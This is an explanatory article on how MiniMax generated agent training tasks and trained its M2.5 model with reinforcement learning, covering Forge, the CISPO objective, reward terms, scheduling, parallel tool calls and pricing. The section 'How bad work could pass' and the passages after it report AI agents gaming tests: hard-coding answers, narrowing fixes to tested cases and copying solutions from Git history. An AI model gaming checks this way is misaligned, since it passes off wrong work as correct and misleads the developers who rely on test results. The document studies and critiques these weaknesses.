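To build command-line tasks, MiniMax started with Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The company kept posts that had an accepted answer, concerned topics like scripting, debugging or system settings, and could be reproduced in a Linux container. A question about finding the largest files on a disk might become a task to write the names of the ten largest to a particular file.

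An agent then writes the Docker set-up and a test script, runs the test, and repairs its work until the test passes or it runs out of attempts. MiniMax then makes harder versions of the task by removing hints such as file locations and expected outputs. All versions of a task share one set of tests, which keeps the tests from depending on the wording of any one version. MiniMax prefers versions that have fewer hints and that models solve less often.

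In these tasks, a model writes the tests as well as the environment, and such tests are often wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write tests to catch incorrect bug fixes. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the correct fix. Running each test before using it, as MiniMax does, should remove many such faults, but it can't show that the test checks for what the original question was about.

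### Search, spreadsheets and office documents

For search tasks, MiniMax makes questions harder by removing clues or making them vaguer. In *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li et al., 2025), a study that MiniMax researchers wrote with two universities, an agent first explores the web from a single topic. In one example, the agent went from Brazil's football team to the 1950 World Cup, then to a referee who later became chairman of an English club, and then to that club's win over Manchester United in the 1976 FA Cup final. The first version of the question named the losing team, gave the winning scorer's age at death, and asked when he scored the goal. A model then rewrote the question, leaving out the age and replacing "Manchester United" with a "First Division giant", but kept the same answer, the 83rd minute.

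After such rewriting, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the questions fell from 86.6% to 67.1%, and its average number of turns rose from 7.9 to 9.9. Some of the drop in accuracy could have come from descriptions that had become vague enough to fit more than one match, which would also lead to wrong answers.

MiniMax checks short answers against the known answer and accepts a run only if the agent found evidence for its answer on the web, so a model that answers from memory should fail. When a question calls for a full report, a model scores it on accuracy, openness about sources, and how it handles uncertainty and risk. Many of the example runs for search and office work came from unnamed "strong teacher models".

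Some of the finance tasks start from the answer. In the method described in *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent first runs real tools, and a model then writes a question that their output can answer. If a tool returns a company's revenue as $40 million one year and $50 million the next, the model might ask for the growth rate, which is 25%. Writing the question first would risk asking for something the tools can't provide. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on such tasks, using 373 tools across finance, medicine and other fields, and raised its average score on nine tests by 22 points. Increasing the variety of tasks helped more than increasing their number, even with a quarter of the data.

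MiniMax makes spreadsheet tasks in a similar way. An agent performs a series of operations on a real workbook, and a model works backwards from the result to a question. Separate software checks each attempt by recalculating the formulas and comparing the cells with the correct workbook. If several workbooks could be right, a model or an agent judges the attempt.

The other office tasks are reports, memos and similar documents. MiniMax began with tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, and generated many more, each with supporting files, from public lists of occupations. These documents have no single correct version, so MiniMax grades them against criteria that cover good and bad behaviour, critical errors, depth of reasoning and suitability for the region. It also removes runs that invent data or references. For slides, it also checks the layout automatically and has a model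 judge images of the finished pages.

MiniMax started from GDPval to build the training tasks, and it used the same set of tasks to build GDPval-MM, one of its office benchmarks for M2.5. M2.5 may therefore have trained on some of the tasks it was tested on. MiniMax doesn't say whether it kept the training and test tasks separate.

### How bad work could pass

The table shows which parts of each check a program can decide and which depend on a model's judgement. The last column gives hypothetical examples of poor work that could still pass.

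| Task | Decided by a program | Judged by a model | Poor work that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Tests from the pull request | Nothing in the score | A fix that works only for the tested cases |
| Code review | Nothing | The reported defects | A false defect that the second model accepts |
| Application | Building, starting, loading | Features and appearance | A website that loses its recipes after a restart |
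| Terminal task | Tests written by a model | Nothing in the score | A script that prints the expected answer without computing it |
| Web search | Match with the known answer | Probably the evidence | A lucky guess with a loosely related page |
| Spreadsheet | Cell values | Open-ended parts | A typed number where a formula belongs |
| Report or slides | Basic layout of slides | Content and appearance | A convincing report with one wrong figure |

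Bug-fixing tasks have some of the most objective rewards, but even their tests accept many wrong fixes. Rajan asked models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran each one alongside the correct fix to see whether it behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. One fix applied its security settings only to the exact file names in the test. Both models could see part of the correct fix, which an agent in training can't, and without it Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. Some of these fixes may also be reasonable alternatives, since a fix can behave differently from the reference fix and still be correct.

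Rajan's audit of real training data is closer to MiniMax's situation, because nobody had asked for wrong fixes. The SWE-smith project had released thousands of runs that passed their tests, and a coding model had trained on them. Rajan examined 873 whose code differed from the original fix, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of them wrong. One fix checked for the random numbers used in the test and returned the answers from a hard-coded table. In R2E-Gym, another public collection, the figure was 5.4%. MiniMax hasn't published an audit like this of its own tasks, but at similar rates its accepted runs would include thousands of wrong fixes.

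The tests also leave out much of what developers care about. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't respond to feedback, so METR doesn't treat this result as a fundamental limit on their abilities.

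Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, choosing problems that models often failed, and reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to check their own change, which another correct solution may not match. This applies to any task made from pull requests. MiniMax's comparison of descriptions and tests addresses this, but it relies on a model to notice the mismatch.

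Models are not very reliable at such judgements. Rajan had one predict whether newly written tests would block particular wrong fixes, then ran the tests. Of the 61 "yes" predictions for which the run gave a clear result, 30 were wrong. MiniMax's verifying agent has an advantage because it uses the application before judging it, while the second model in a code-review task has only the text.

An agent can also pass a sound test by copying the solution. *Maco-RL* (2026) found its models taking fixes from a project's Git history or from spare copies of the code, so it removed both and protected the test files from changes. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model it tested, including MiniMax's later M2.7 and M3.1-flash, looked for existing answers to hard problems. It argues that models learn this from training environments that leak answers. Gui didn't test M2.5. MiniMax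 removed Git from the environments when it tested M2 on SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't say whether it did the same for training.

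## How reinforcement learning was run on agent tasks

Reinforcement learning makes well-scored behaviour more likely. It is fairly easy to organise when the model answers a mathematics question in one go, but harder for agent tasks, where an attempt can take hours and involve thousands of actions inside a harness that somebody else wrote. MiniMax built a system called Forge for training on agent tasks. The fullest account specific to M2.5 is MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), a post dated 13 February, the day the company released the weights.

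MiniMax designed Forge before M2.5, at the start of its work on M2. The company describes the parts in some detail but has published few measurements of what each contributes. The main exception is CISPO, the rule that turns rewards into changes to the model. Both MiniMax and outside researchers have compared it with alternatives.

### What counts as the environment

Forge treats an agent run as an exchange between the model and everything else. The tools, the files and the harness all count as the environment, and so does any software that shortens or rewrites the context. At step t, the state sₜ is the text in the model's context. The action aₜ is the model's whole reply, which might contain reasoning, a tool request, or instructions for a sub-agent, a second agent that takes on part of the work. The environment carries out the request and returns an observation oₜ. In the notation of *The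 MiniMax-M2 Series*, the next state is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

where f can be any procedure. In a simple harness, f adds the reply and the tool's result to the end of the context. In a more elaborate one, it might delete old test logs or replace a long history with a summary. Forge doesn't need to know which, because each pair of state and action is a separate training sample. It needs only the text that went into the model, the text that came out, and the rewards.

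MiniMax wanted this flexibility because the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. M2.1's scores on SWE-bench Verified, for example, had varied by seven points between harnesses. Many training systems require the agent and the training software to share internal data, so engineers who want to train in a complicated harness have to build a simplified copy of it. The model then learns in different conditions from those in which people will use it.

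### One run through Forge

Forge has agents and their environments on one side and two engines on the other. The rollout engine runs the model to generate text (a "rollout" is an attempt during training), and the training engine updates the model. Between the two sides, a gateway handles the agents' requests to the model and a data pool stores the results.

Take the bill-splitting bug from the previous section, where three shares of $10.00 add up to only $9.99. A training run on it would go roughly as follows:

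1. The harness puts the bug report into a request and sends it to the gateway, much as it would send a request to any company's model.
2. The gateway forwards the request to the rollout engine. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to open the file that calculates the shares. The gateway returns this reply to the harness, and Forge keeps a record of both texts.
3. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the context and sends a second request. The exchange continues through an edit and a test until the agent stops, after perhaps 12 requests.
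4. The fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests run on the edited code, and their result becomes the main part of the reward.
5. The 12 pairs of context and reply wait in the data pool with their rewards.
6. The training engine takes them out along with samples from other runs, works out how to change the parameters, and sends the new weights to the rollout engine. Later requests go to the updated model.

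The data pool lets the agents and the training engine run at their own speeds. MiniMax reports that Forge processed millions of samples a day during M2.5's development, with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens. Connecting another harness takes little work. In January, MiniMax listed four functions an engineer had to supply, which prepare the run, carry it out, process the results, and calculate the reward.

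### Closed harnesses and edited contexts

Forge can work from requests and replies alone, so it can train a model inside a harness whose internal workings are hidden. MiniMax calls such a harness a black-box agent, and trained M2.5 in one called "OpenCode Agent", named after an open-source coding harness. In total, MiniMax connected hundreds of types of harness and thousands of tool formats to Forge. The Forge post also mentions more than a hundred thousand "agent scaffolds and environments", most of which must be environments.

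The OpenCode training weakens a claim in M2.5's launch post. MiniMax presented the model's SWE-bench Verified results in Droid and OpenCode as a test of how well it generalises to harnesses outside its training. Unless the OpenCode Agent differs a lot from the public OpenCode, only the Droid result can serve as that test.

With a white-box agent, Forge also has access to the harness's rules for managing context. MiniMax used this mainly for long tasks such as web research, where old pages and abandoned ideas accumulate until the model misses important details, even though everything still fits in the context window. A harness can remove some of this material, but MiniMax found that a model does worse when its context changes abruptly in use if that never happened during training.

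MiniMax therefore included the clearing in the training runs. As with deleted reasoning, an agent that loses a conclusion this way has to work it out again, so reinforcement learning favours replies that restate necessary facts in parts of the context that won't be cleared. MiniMax reports that the model performs noticeably better in harnesses that manage context, but gives no figures. The training also resembles MiniMax's setup for BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, in which the harness discards all history once the context is more than 30% full. This is an exception to MiniMax's usual advice to keep earlier reasoning.

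*OPENFORGE RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that recording requests is a workable way to train. Its open-source system, which is separate from MiniMax's, also places a recording program between the harness and the model. The researchers fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 892 successful runs generated with M2.5. They then used reinforcement learning on 343 everyday office and research tasks, spread over four harnesses.

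On ClawEval, a test of such tasks, reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks the model solved in all three attempts from 21.7% to 31.7%. The share it solved at least once rose only from 52.1% to 55.9%, so the training mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. Some harnesses were much harder to learn than others, and the model remained poor at recovering from errors. Yu and colleagues had to discard runs that ended in a network fault or a harness crash, because training would otherwise have penalized the correct steps in them. Their system used a different learning rule from MiniMax's, so their results are evidence for the recording method but not for CISPO.

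### The CISPO objective

MiniMax introduced CISPO in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), its paper on an earlier reasoning model. The name stands for "clipped IS-weight policy optimization". IS is importance sampling, a standard way to learn from data that a slightly different model produced. For each task the model makes several attempts, and training changes the parameters so as to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E [ (1 / Σᵢ Lᵢ) · Σᵢ Σₜ sg(ρ̂ᵢ,ₜ) · Âᵢ,ₜ · log π_θ(oᵢ,ₜ | q, oᵢ,<ₜ) ]

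The ratio ρ and its capped version ρ̂ are

ρᵢ,ₜ = π_θ(oᵢ,ₜ | q, oᵢ,<ₜ) / π_old(oᵢ,ₜ | q, oᵢ,<ₜ)

ρ̂ᵢ,ₜ = clip(ρᵢ,ₜ, 0, 1 + ε)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's current parameters |
| J(θ) | The quantity that training tries to increase |
| E | The average over tasks and over the attempts at them |
| q | The task |
| i | The number of the attempt |
| t | The position of a token within the attempt |
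| Lᵢ | The length of attempt i in tokens |
| oᵢ,ₜ | Token t of attempt i |
| oᵢ,<ₜ | All the tokens before it in that attempt |
| π_θ | The probability of the token under the current model |
| π_old | Its probability under the version that generated the attempt |
| ρᵢ,ₜ | The first probability divided by the second |
| ε | A setting that fixes the cap, 1 + ε |
| clip | A function that moves any value outside the limits to the nearest limit |
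| sg | "Stop-gradient", which makes training treat the capped ratio as a fixed number |
| Âᵢ,ₜ | The advantage, or how much better than a baseline the run's rewards were from this token on |

The most important part is the product of the advantage and the logarithm of the token's probability. Training raises J by making the token more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Dividing by the total number of tokens gives every token in the group the same basic weight, whether it comes from a short attempt or a long one.

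The ratio is necessary because the training engine updates the model several times on the same batch of attempts, so after the first update the current model is no longer the one that generated them. If the current model would produce a token three times as often as the old one, the token should count three times as much. But some ratios become very large, and a few odd tokens could dominate an update. CISPO's cap on the ratio limits their influence.

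### One token with numbers

Suppose the model is working through a problem and writes "Wait", a token that had a probability of 0.01. The model then finds a mistake and the attempt succeeds, with an advantage of 0.5. An update raises the probability of "Wait" there to 0.03, so at the next update the ratio is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3.

MiniMax hasn't published the cap it used for M2.5. If the cap were 2, CISPO would replace the ratio of 3 with 2 and multiply that by the advantage of 0.5, giving the token a weight of 1 instead of the uncapped 1.5. Training would still make "Wait" more likely, but by a smaller amount.

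The older standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), puts the limit in a different place. So does GRPO, a widely used variant that judges each attempt against others at the same task. For each token, they use the smaller of two values:

min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

With a typical ε of 0.2, the first value is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the second is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the method uses the smaller value, 0.6. A small change in the probability of "Wait" would not change this value. The token's gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, is therefore zero, and "Wait" has no direct effect on the update.

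MiniMax ran into this problem while training M1. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait" often mark where the reasoning changes direction, but the untrained model rarely produced them. Because they started with low probabilities, a single update could push their ratios past the limit. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates on each batch, so these words could contribute to the first round and then to none of the other 15. DAPO, a method from ByteDance, raises the upper limit so that more of these words can keep contributing, but MiniMax found this worked less well in its set-up.

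Capping the ratio introduces a small bias, because a token that should count three times counts only twice, but it makes the updates vary less from batch to batch. MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO by training Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model, on mathematics problems with each method. On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, CISPO did better than both after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's performance in half the steps. The experiment did not involve agents or the M2 architecture.

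### Tests of CISPO by other researchers

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods, mostly on mathematics, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. CISPO reached a substantially higher final pass rate than DAPO. Late in training, it was also slightly ahead of GSPO, a method that computes one ratio for a whole answer instead of one for each token. The paper's recommended recipe uses CISPO. Replacing it with DAPO in the finished recipe produced a model at about the same level but took more computation. CISPO was also much less sensitive to the choice of cap, so a company doesn't have to search for the right value.

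The same study also supports a fix MiniMax found while training M1. The rollout engine and the training engine run different software, and rounding can make them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. If one gets 0.010 and the other 0.012, the ratio is already 1.2 before any training. M1's rewards barely rose until MiniMax calculated the model's last layer at higher precision in both engines. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, this change raised the pass rate that training was approaching from 0.52 to 0.61. MiniMax doesn't say whether it kept the fix for M2.5, though it had little reason to drop it.

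Khatri and colleagues left agents to future work, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CISPO on agent tasks in *ARLArena*, and it did badly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on household chores in the text game ALFWorld, online shopping, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and mathematics with tools. CISPO averaged 34.03 across the tasks, compared with 46.16 for GRPO and 52.28 for GSPO. In ALFWorld, it improved faster than GRPO at first but collapsed at around step 130, when the updates became very large and the model produced far fewer correctly formatted commands.

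To find the cause, Wang and colleagues examined a similar method that had collapsed in the same way. The trouble came mainly from attempts with a negative advantage and a low ratio, meaning unsuccessful behaviour that the model had already become less likely to repeat. PPO stops lowering the probability of such tokens once their ratio falls below its lower limit, but CISPO continues to lower it. When Wang and colleagues left these attempts out of training, CISPO's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 54.42% to 78.88%, compared with 62.36% for GRPO.

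M2.5's training may have avoided this collapse. According to MiniMax's January post, tool use had made runs noisier in the M2 generation, so the company had begun to filter out runs with abnormal statistics. This is close to the remedy that worked in ALFWorld. The two versions of CISPO may also have had different lower limits on the ratio. MiniMax lets the ratio fall to zero, while Wang and colleagues' formula has a minimum of 1 − ε. If that minimum were 0.8, a token with a ratio of 0.1, the kind that caused the collapse, would count eight times as much as in MiniMax's version.

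Their model was also far smaller than M2.5, so the result doesn't establish how CISPO behaves at M2.5's size. But it suggests that MiniMax's filtering may have been as important as CISPO. MiniMax hasn't published a comparison of agent training with and without the filter.

### The reward

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives the reward at each step as

r = α · r_process + β · r_speed + r_performance

The performance term is the score for the task, such as whether the tests pass. The speed term rewards runs that finish sooner, and the process term scores the model's behaviour during the run. The coefficients α and β weight the speed and process terms relative to the performance term. MiniMax hasn't published their values.

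A single reward at the end gives very little information about a long run. M2.5 can work through up to 192,000 tokens, so eight full-length attempts at a task may contain about 1.5 million tokens but produce only eight pass-or-fail results. A successful run may include a pointless search, two broken tool calls and one good idea, all of which get the same credit from a final reward. This evens out over enough attempts, because good ideas appear more often in successful runs, but until then the updates are very noisy.

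The process term adds rewards during the run. MiniMax penalises the model for mixing languages and for tool requests in the wrong format, and rewards well-structured reasoning between actions. These examples mostly concern form, so a correctly formatted request to open the wrong file would probably not be penalised. If α were too high, a model could also gain more from well-structured reasoning than from solving the task.

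To get the advantage of a token, MiniMax adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the run and subtracts a baseline B:

Âᵢ,ₜ = Σₚ₌ₜᵀ rₚ − Bᵢ

Here p indexes the steps from t to the last step, T. Leaving out earlier rewards makes sense because an action can't affect them. For example, a four-step run might have a badly formatted tool request in its second step, with a penalty of 0.2, and end with a reward of 1 because the tests pass. This example leaves out speed and uses a baseline of 0.5.

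| Step | Reward at the step | Rewards from here on | Advantage | Advantage without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bad request still has a positive advantage because the run succeeded, but training reinforces it less than the later steps. The first step also loses some credit, although nothing was wrong with it, so the process term shows only roughly where a fault lies.

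MiniMax says each run has its own baseline but doesn't explain how it calculates it. The baseline can't be a plain average of the run's totals, because in a run without penalties that average would cancel the final reward. GRPO uses the average result of several attempts at the same task, and MiniMax may do something similar.

The formula with α and β comes from the May 2026 technical report and may not be exactly what M2.5 used. The advantage formula in MiniMax's *Forge* post sums only speed and performance, without coefficients, though the post's text and M2.5's launch post both describe a process reward. MiniMax claims that the process term substantially improves credit assignment, but it hasn't published a comparison of training with and without the term.

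### Mixing different kinds of task

MiniMax mixed its tasks during reinforcement learning, so that a single update could draw on a logic puzzle, a bug fix, a web search and an ordinary question. It did this because a model that trains only on agent tasks can lose some of its ability in mathematics or general knowledge, and because training on one subject after another can let each stage undo some of what the model learned in the previous one.

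According to the technical report, every stage of training includes four groups of tasks: reasoning, coding, agent and general. Early stages have more reasoning and general tasks, and later stages have more coding and agent tasks. MiniMax also moves towards harder tasks as training proceeds, and raises the maximum context length separately for each group. For example, the model might learn to do short web searches before it attempts ones that fill most of the context window.

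The February post, which is specifically about M2.5, lists only reasoning, general questions and agent tasks in the mixture, which it presents as an alternative to training in stages. The two accounts are compatible if MiniMax counted coding as agent work and used "stages" to mean training on one subject at a time. MiniMax claims that mixing improved both general ability and performance on specific tasks, but it hasn't published results for a model trained on the same tasks in sequence.

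### Long and short runs in one queue

Some agent runs finish in seconds and others take hours, so the training engine needs a rule for which finished run to use next. Suppose ten runs start at the same time. Run 2 works on a difficult bug and takes two hours, while the others take about ten minutes each.

If the engine takes the runs strictly in order, it uses run 1 and then idles for nearly two hours while eight finished runs wait behind run 2. If it takes whichever run finishes first, it stays busy but uses all the easy tasks before the hard one. Over thousands of runs, the early updates would come mostly from short, easy tasks and the later ones from clusters of hard tasks. MiniMax found that this shift makes training unstable.

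Its solution, windowed first-in-first-out scheduling, limits which runs the engine can take. With a window of three, the engine can at first take only runs 1, 2 and 3. It takes runs 1 and 3 when they finish. Removing run 1 from the front of the queue moves the window to runs 2 to 4, so the engine can take run 4 as well. The window now can't move until run 2 is done, so the engine can't take runs 5 to 10, even though they have finished. Two hours after the start, it takes run 2, and the window moves to runs 5 to 7.

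In this small example the engine still spends most of the two hours waiting, and gains only two runs over strict order. The method works better with a longer queue. MiniMax's example window is 30% of the queue, so with 1,000 runs the engine could use up to 299 others while waiting for the one at the front. A larger window reduces waiting but lets more easy tasks move ahead.

Finished runs also become more out of date the longer they wait in the queue, because the model keeps changing. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of out-of-date samples by varying how many attempts they collected before updating the model. Success in ALFWorld fell from 60.80% with the freshest samples to 52.71% with the stalest. MiniMax says a 30% window keeps the order close to strict while greatly reducing idle time, but it has not published measurements of either effect or a comparison of window sizes.

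### Merging shared text

Forge's separate samples repeat much of the same text. The context for an agent's 50th request usually contains most of the context for its 49th, and different attempts at the same task begin with the same instructions. If the training engine handles every sample separately, it processes this shared text repeatedly.

MiniMax's method, prefix tree merging, arranges samples that begin with the same text as a tree, so the engine processes the shared text only once. For example, if ten samples share their first 90,000 tokens and each then adds 1,000 of its own, handling them separately means processing 10 × 91,000 = 910,000 tokens. Merging them reduces this to 90,000 + 10 × 1,000 = 100,000 tokens, which is 9.1 times fewer. The saving in attention computation is a little smaller, about 8.4 times, because each new token must still attend to the whole shared text.

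Merging the samples gives mathematically the same result as processing them separately. In a model like M2.5, the calculations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The shared 90,000 tokens therefore produce the same values in all ten samples, and the engine can reuse them. It then separates the branches again and calculates the learning signal for each sample as usual. If MiniMax implemented merging correctly, no experiment is needed to show that it leaves the quality of training unchanged.

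The size of the speedup is less certain. The launch post reports "approximately 40x" and attributes it to scheduling and merging combined. The Forge post attributes a "40x" speedup to merging alone, and the technical report changes this to "up to 40×". "Up to" is the most plausible wording, because the saving depends on how much text the samples share. With the same 90,000 shared tokens and 1,000 new ones per sample, it would take about 71 samples to cut the token count by a factor of 40. A long agent run could easily provide that many, but merging would save far less on a set of short mathematics questions. MiniMax hasn't published the average speedup across M2.5's mix of tasks.

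Merging speeds up only the training engine. The rollout engine still has to generate every run, and MiniMax sped it up separately. It kept training the small modules that propose several tokens at once, because their guesses would become less accurate as the main model changed. It used separate groups of machines to read existing context and to generate new text, so that neither step delayed the other. It also stored the results of reading a context in a shared cache, which especially helps coding agents because, as Raschka notes, many runs reuse the same project files and tool history.

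MiniMax gives no figures for the effect of these changes on generation speed. For M1, it reported that the full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, which would have cost $534,700 to rent. Neither the launch post nor the Forge post includes comparable figures for M2.5.

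## Parallel tool calls, speed and price

The press's phrase "parallel programming" could have meant several things. For M2.5, MiniMax's documents provide clear evidence of parallel tool calls, a little evidence of teams of agents, and almost none of concurrent code, meaning programs whose parts run at the same time.

MiniMax reports no test of concurrent programming, though it trained M2.5 on Go and Rust, which programmers often choose for concurrent software. Some of the M2 series' training tasks also required making code faster, which can be done by splitting work across processors.

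M2.5 may have practised delegating work during training, because Forge allows a model to give instructions to a sub-agent. But MiniMax published no results for M2.5 delegating, and the feature it calls "Agent Teams" appears in its description of M2.7, which SemiAnalysis summarises.

### Reading four files in one turn

Suppose an agent needs to read four files to find out why a web shop charges the wrong tax. Opening them one at a time, at five seconds per turn, takes 20 seconds. With parallel tool calling, the model requests all four files in one reply, and the harness opens them and returns them together. The reply is longer, so the turn might take seven seconds.

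Parallel calls save more time when the tools are slower. Four sets of tests that each run for a minute take four minutes in sequence but only about one minute in parallel, if the machine can run them all at once.

Parallel calls also reduce the number of tokens processed, because the model processes its whole context again at every turn. If the context starts at 20,000 tokens and each of four files adds 2,000, an agent that opens the files one by one processes 20,000, 22,000, 24,000, 26,000 and 28,000 tokens over five turns, or 120,000 in total, not counting the model's own replies. An agent that opens all four in parallel processes 20,000 and then 28,000, or 48,000 in total.

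Parallel calls work only when they don't depend on each other. An agent that edits a file and runs the tests in the same turn may test the old code. An agent that reads four files at once also has to choose them all before seeing any. If the first file contains the mistake, the other three were unnecessary but stay in the context for the rest of the run.

### The speed reward

MiniMax encouraged parallel calls through the speed term in M2.5's reward. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* defines it as

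r_speed = h( T_completion / T_baseline )

where T_completion is the time the run took, T_baseline is a reference time, and h is a function that decreases as the ratio grows. MiniMax hasn't published h. A simple choice would be h(x) = 1 − x. With a reference time of 20 minutes, a 10-minute run would then earn 0.5, a 20-minute run nothing, and a 30-minute run −0.5.

The reward favours parallel calls because it is based on elapsed time. MiniMax explains in its Forge post that this includes time spent waiting for tools and sub-agents as well as generating text. A penalty on tokens would teach the model to write less, but it would barely distinguish between running four one-minute tests together and running them in sequence. Under the time-based reward, running them together saves three minutes out of 20 and earns an extra 0.15 before scaling by the coefficient β. Raschka likewise notes that two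 runs can use similar numbers of tokens but take very different amounts of time.

Clock time is noisy because a good run on a busy server can take longer than a poor run on an idle one. MiniMax could reduce the noise by taking the reference time from other attempts at the same task under similar conditions, but it doesn't say how it sets the reference.

A more serious concern is that checking takes time. Suppose β is 0.2, a correct solution earns a reward of 1, and a final round of tests would take five minutes. With the simple h above, those five minutes would reduce the agent's reward by 0.2 × 5/20 = 0.05. Running the tests is then worthwhile only if they turn a failed attempt into a successful one more than once in 20 runs. If β were 1, the threshold would be once in four runs.

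Some useful checks would only lower the agent's reward. In the bill-splitting example, trying an $11.00 bill would reveal the lost cent that the task's own tests miss. But skipping this check would leave the agent's performance reward unchanged and raise its speed reward.

The formula, as published, also rewards speed when the run fails. With β at 0.2, an agent that gives up immediately earns almost 0.2, while one that works for the full 20 minutes with a 10% chance of success earns 0.1 on average. MiniMax may give the speed reward only to successful runs, or use a β small enough that this doesn't matter.

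MiniMax says it achieved an optimal balance between intelligence and speed, but it hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without the speed reward. OpenHands, which makes a coding harness, reports some careless mistakes from its early tests in *MiniMax M2.5* (2026). The model once pushed code to the wrong branch and sometimes left out the required tags around its answer. Many models make mistakes like these, and there is no evidence linking them to the speed reward.

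### The "37% faster" claim

In the launch post, MiniMax reported that M2.5 completed SWE-bench Verified 37% faster than M2.1, with the average time per task falling from 31.3 minutes to 22.8. The 37% is the increase in tasks completed per hour, which corresponds to a 27% reduction in time per task.

| | M2.1 | M2.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 31.3 | 22.8 | −27% |
| Tokens per task | 3.72 million | 3.52 million | −5% |
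| Tokens per minute | 119,000 | 154,000 | +30% |

Using fewer tokens explains only a small part of the time saved. If M2.5 had processed tokens at M2.1's rate, its average task would have taken 29.6 minutes. The other 6.8 minutes of the saving came from processing more tokens per minute.

Parallel tool calls can raise that rate because the agent spends less time waiting for tools, and MiniMax names them as a reason for the improvement. Faster text generation also raises it, and MiniMax doesn't separate the two effects. The company serves M2.5 at up to 100 tokens per second but doesn't say how fast M2.1 ran in the test. Writing 50,000 tokens takes 16.7 minutes at 50 tokens per second and 8.3 minutes at 100, so a doubling of speed could account for nearly the whole gain without any change in how the model used tools.

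The small drop in tokens also suggests that M2.5 didn't replace a large share of its turns with parallel calls. In the four-file example, making that change cut tokens by more than half. M2.5 could still have saved a lot of time by running a few slow tools together, or it could have used the saved turns for other work.

MiniMax reports that M2.5 needed about 20% fewer rounds than M2.1 across several web research tests, including BrowseComp, and attributes this to more precise searching. Sending several searches in one round would also reduce the number of rounds.

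Outside tests didn't find a general increase in efficiency. M2.5 used about 56 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index and M2.1 used about 58 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5: Everything You Need to Know*. In *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, M2.5 was slightly slower than M2.1, at 6 minutes 43 seconds per task against 6 minutes 26 seconds. Vals AI used mini-swe-agent, which gives the model only a command line. That leaves less room for parallel calls than Claude Code, the harness in MiniMax's test. Parallel calls could therefore explain why MiniMax found a gain and Vals AI didn't, but the difference could also arise if Vals AI ran both models at the same serving speed and MiniMax didn't.

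### What an hour costs

MiniMax advertised that M2.5 costs $1 for an hour of continuous use at 100 tokens per second, and $0.30 at 50 tokens per second. In the launch post, it priced the faster M2.5-Lightning at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens, and the standard version at half that.

The standard version was half the price of Lightning only for output. *Day 0 Support*, by Kankute, Dholakia and Jaffer, lists launch-day prices of $0.30 for input in both versions, and $1.20 for output in the standard version and $2.40 in Lightning. MiniMax had charged these same prices for the two versions of M2.1 in January. A later price list, MiniMax's *Pay as You Go*, lists the fast version as "M2.5-highspeed" and doubles its input price to $0.60.

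Higher speed costs more because each chip can serve fewer users at once. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of serving the model on Nvidia's B200 chips at $0.11 per million tokens when each user gets 46 tokens per second, and at $0.35 when each gets 85.

At 100 tokens per second, Lightning writes 360,000 tokens in an hour, which costs $0.86. The standard version writes 180,000 tokens in the same time for $0.22. MiniMax's hourly figures of $1 and $0.30 are slightly higher, but the difference covers only about 450,000 input tokens for Lightning and 280,000 for the standard version.

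A coding agent reads far more tokens than it writes. At the rate in MiniMax's own test, M2.5 processes about 9.3 million tokens an hour. Even if it wrote without pause at 100 tokens per second, output would be less than 4% of that total. Nearly all the rest is context that the model processes again at each turn.

Caching makes this affordable, because the provider can reuse its earlier work when a new request begins with the same text as the last one. At launch, MiniMax charged $0.03 per million tokens for reading from the cache, a tenth of the normal input price, and $0.375 for writing to it. The table shows the estimated cost of one hour with Lightning, assuming 9 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, with either none or 90% of the input read from the cache.

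| | No caching | 90% from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Output, 200,000 tokens | $0.48 | $0.48 |
| New input | $2.70 | $0.34 |
| Input from the cache | none | $0.24 |
| Total | $3.18 | $1.06 |

MiniMax's "$1 an hour" is therefore about right for a coding agent with good caching, although the calculation behind it seems to include little besides output. Without caching, an hour costs three times as much. Costs also rise if the harness rewrites early parts of the context, because the next request no longer begins with the same text.

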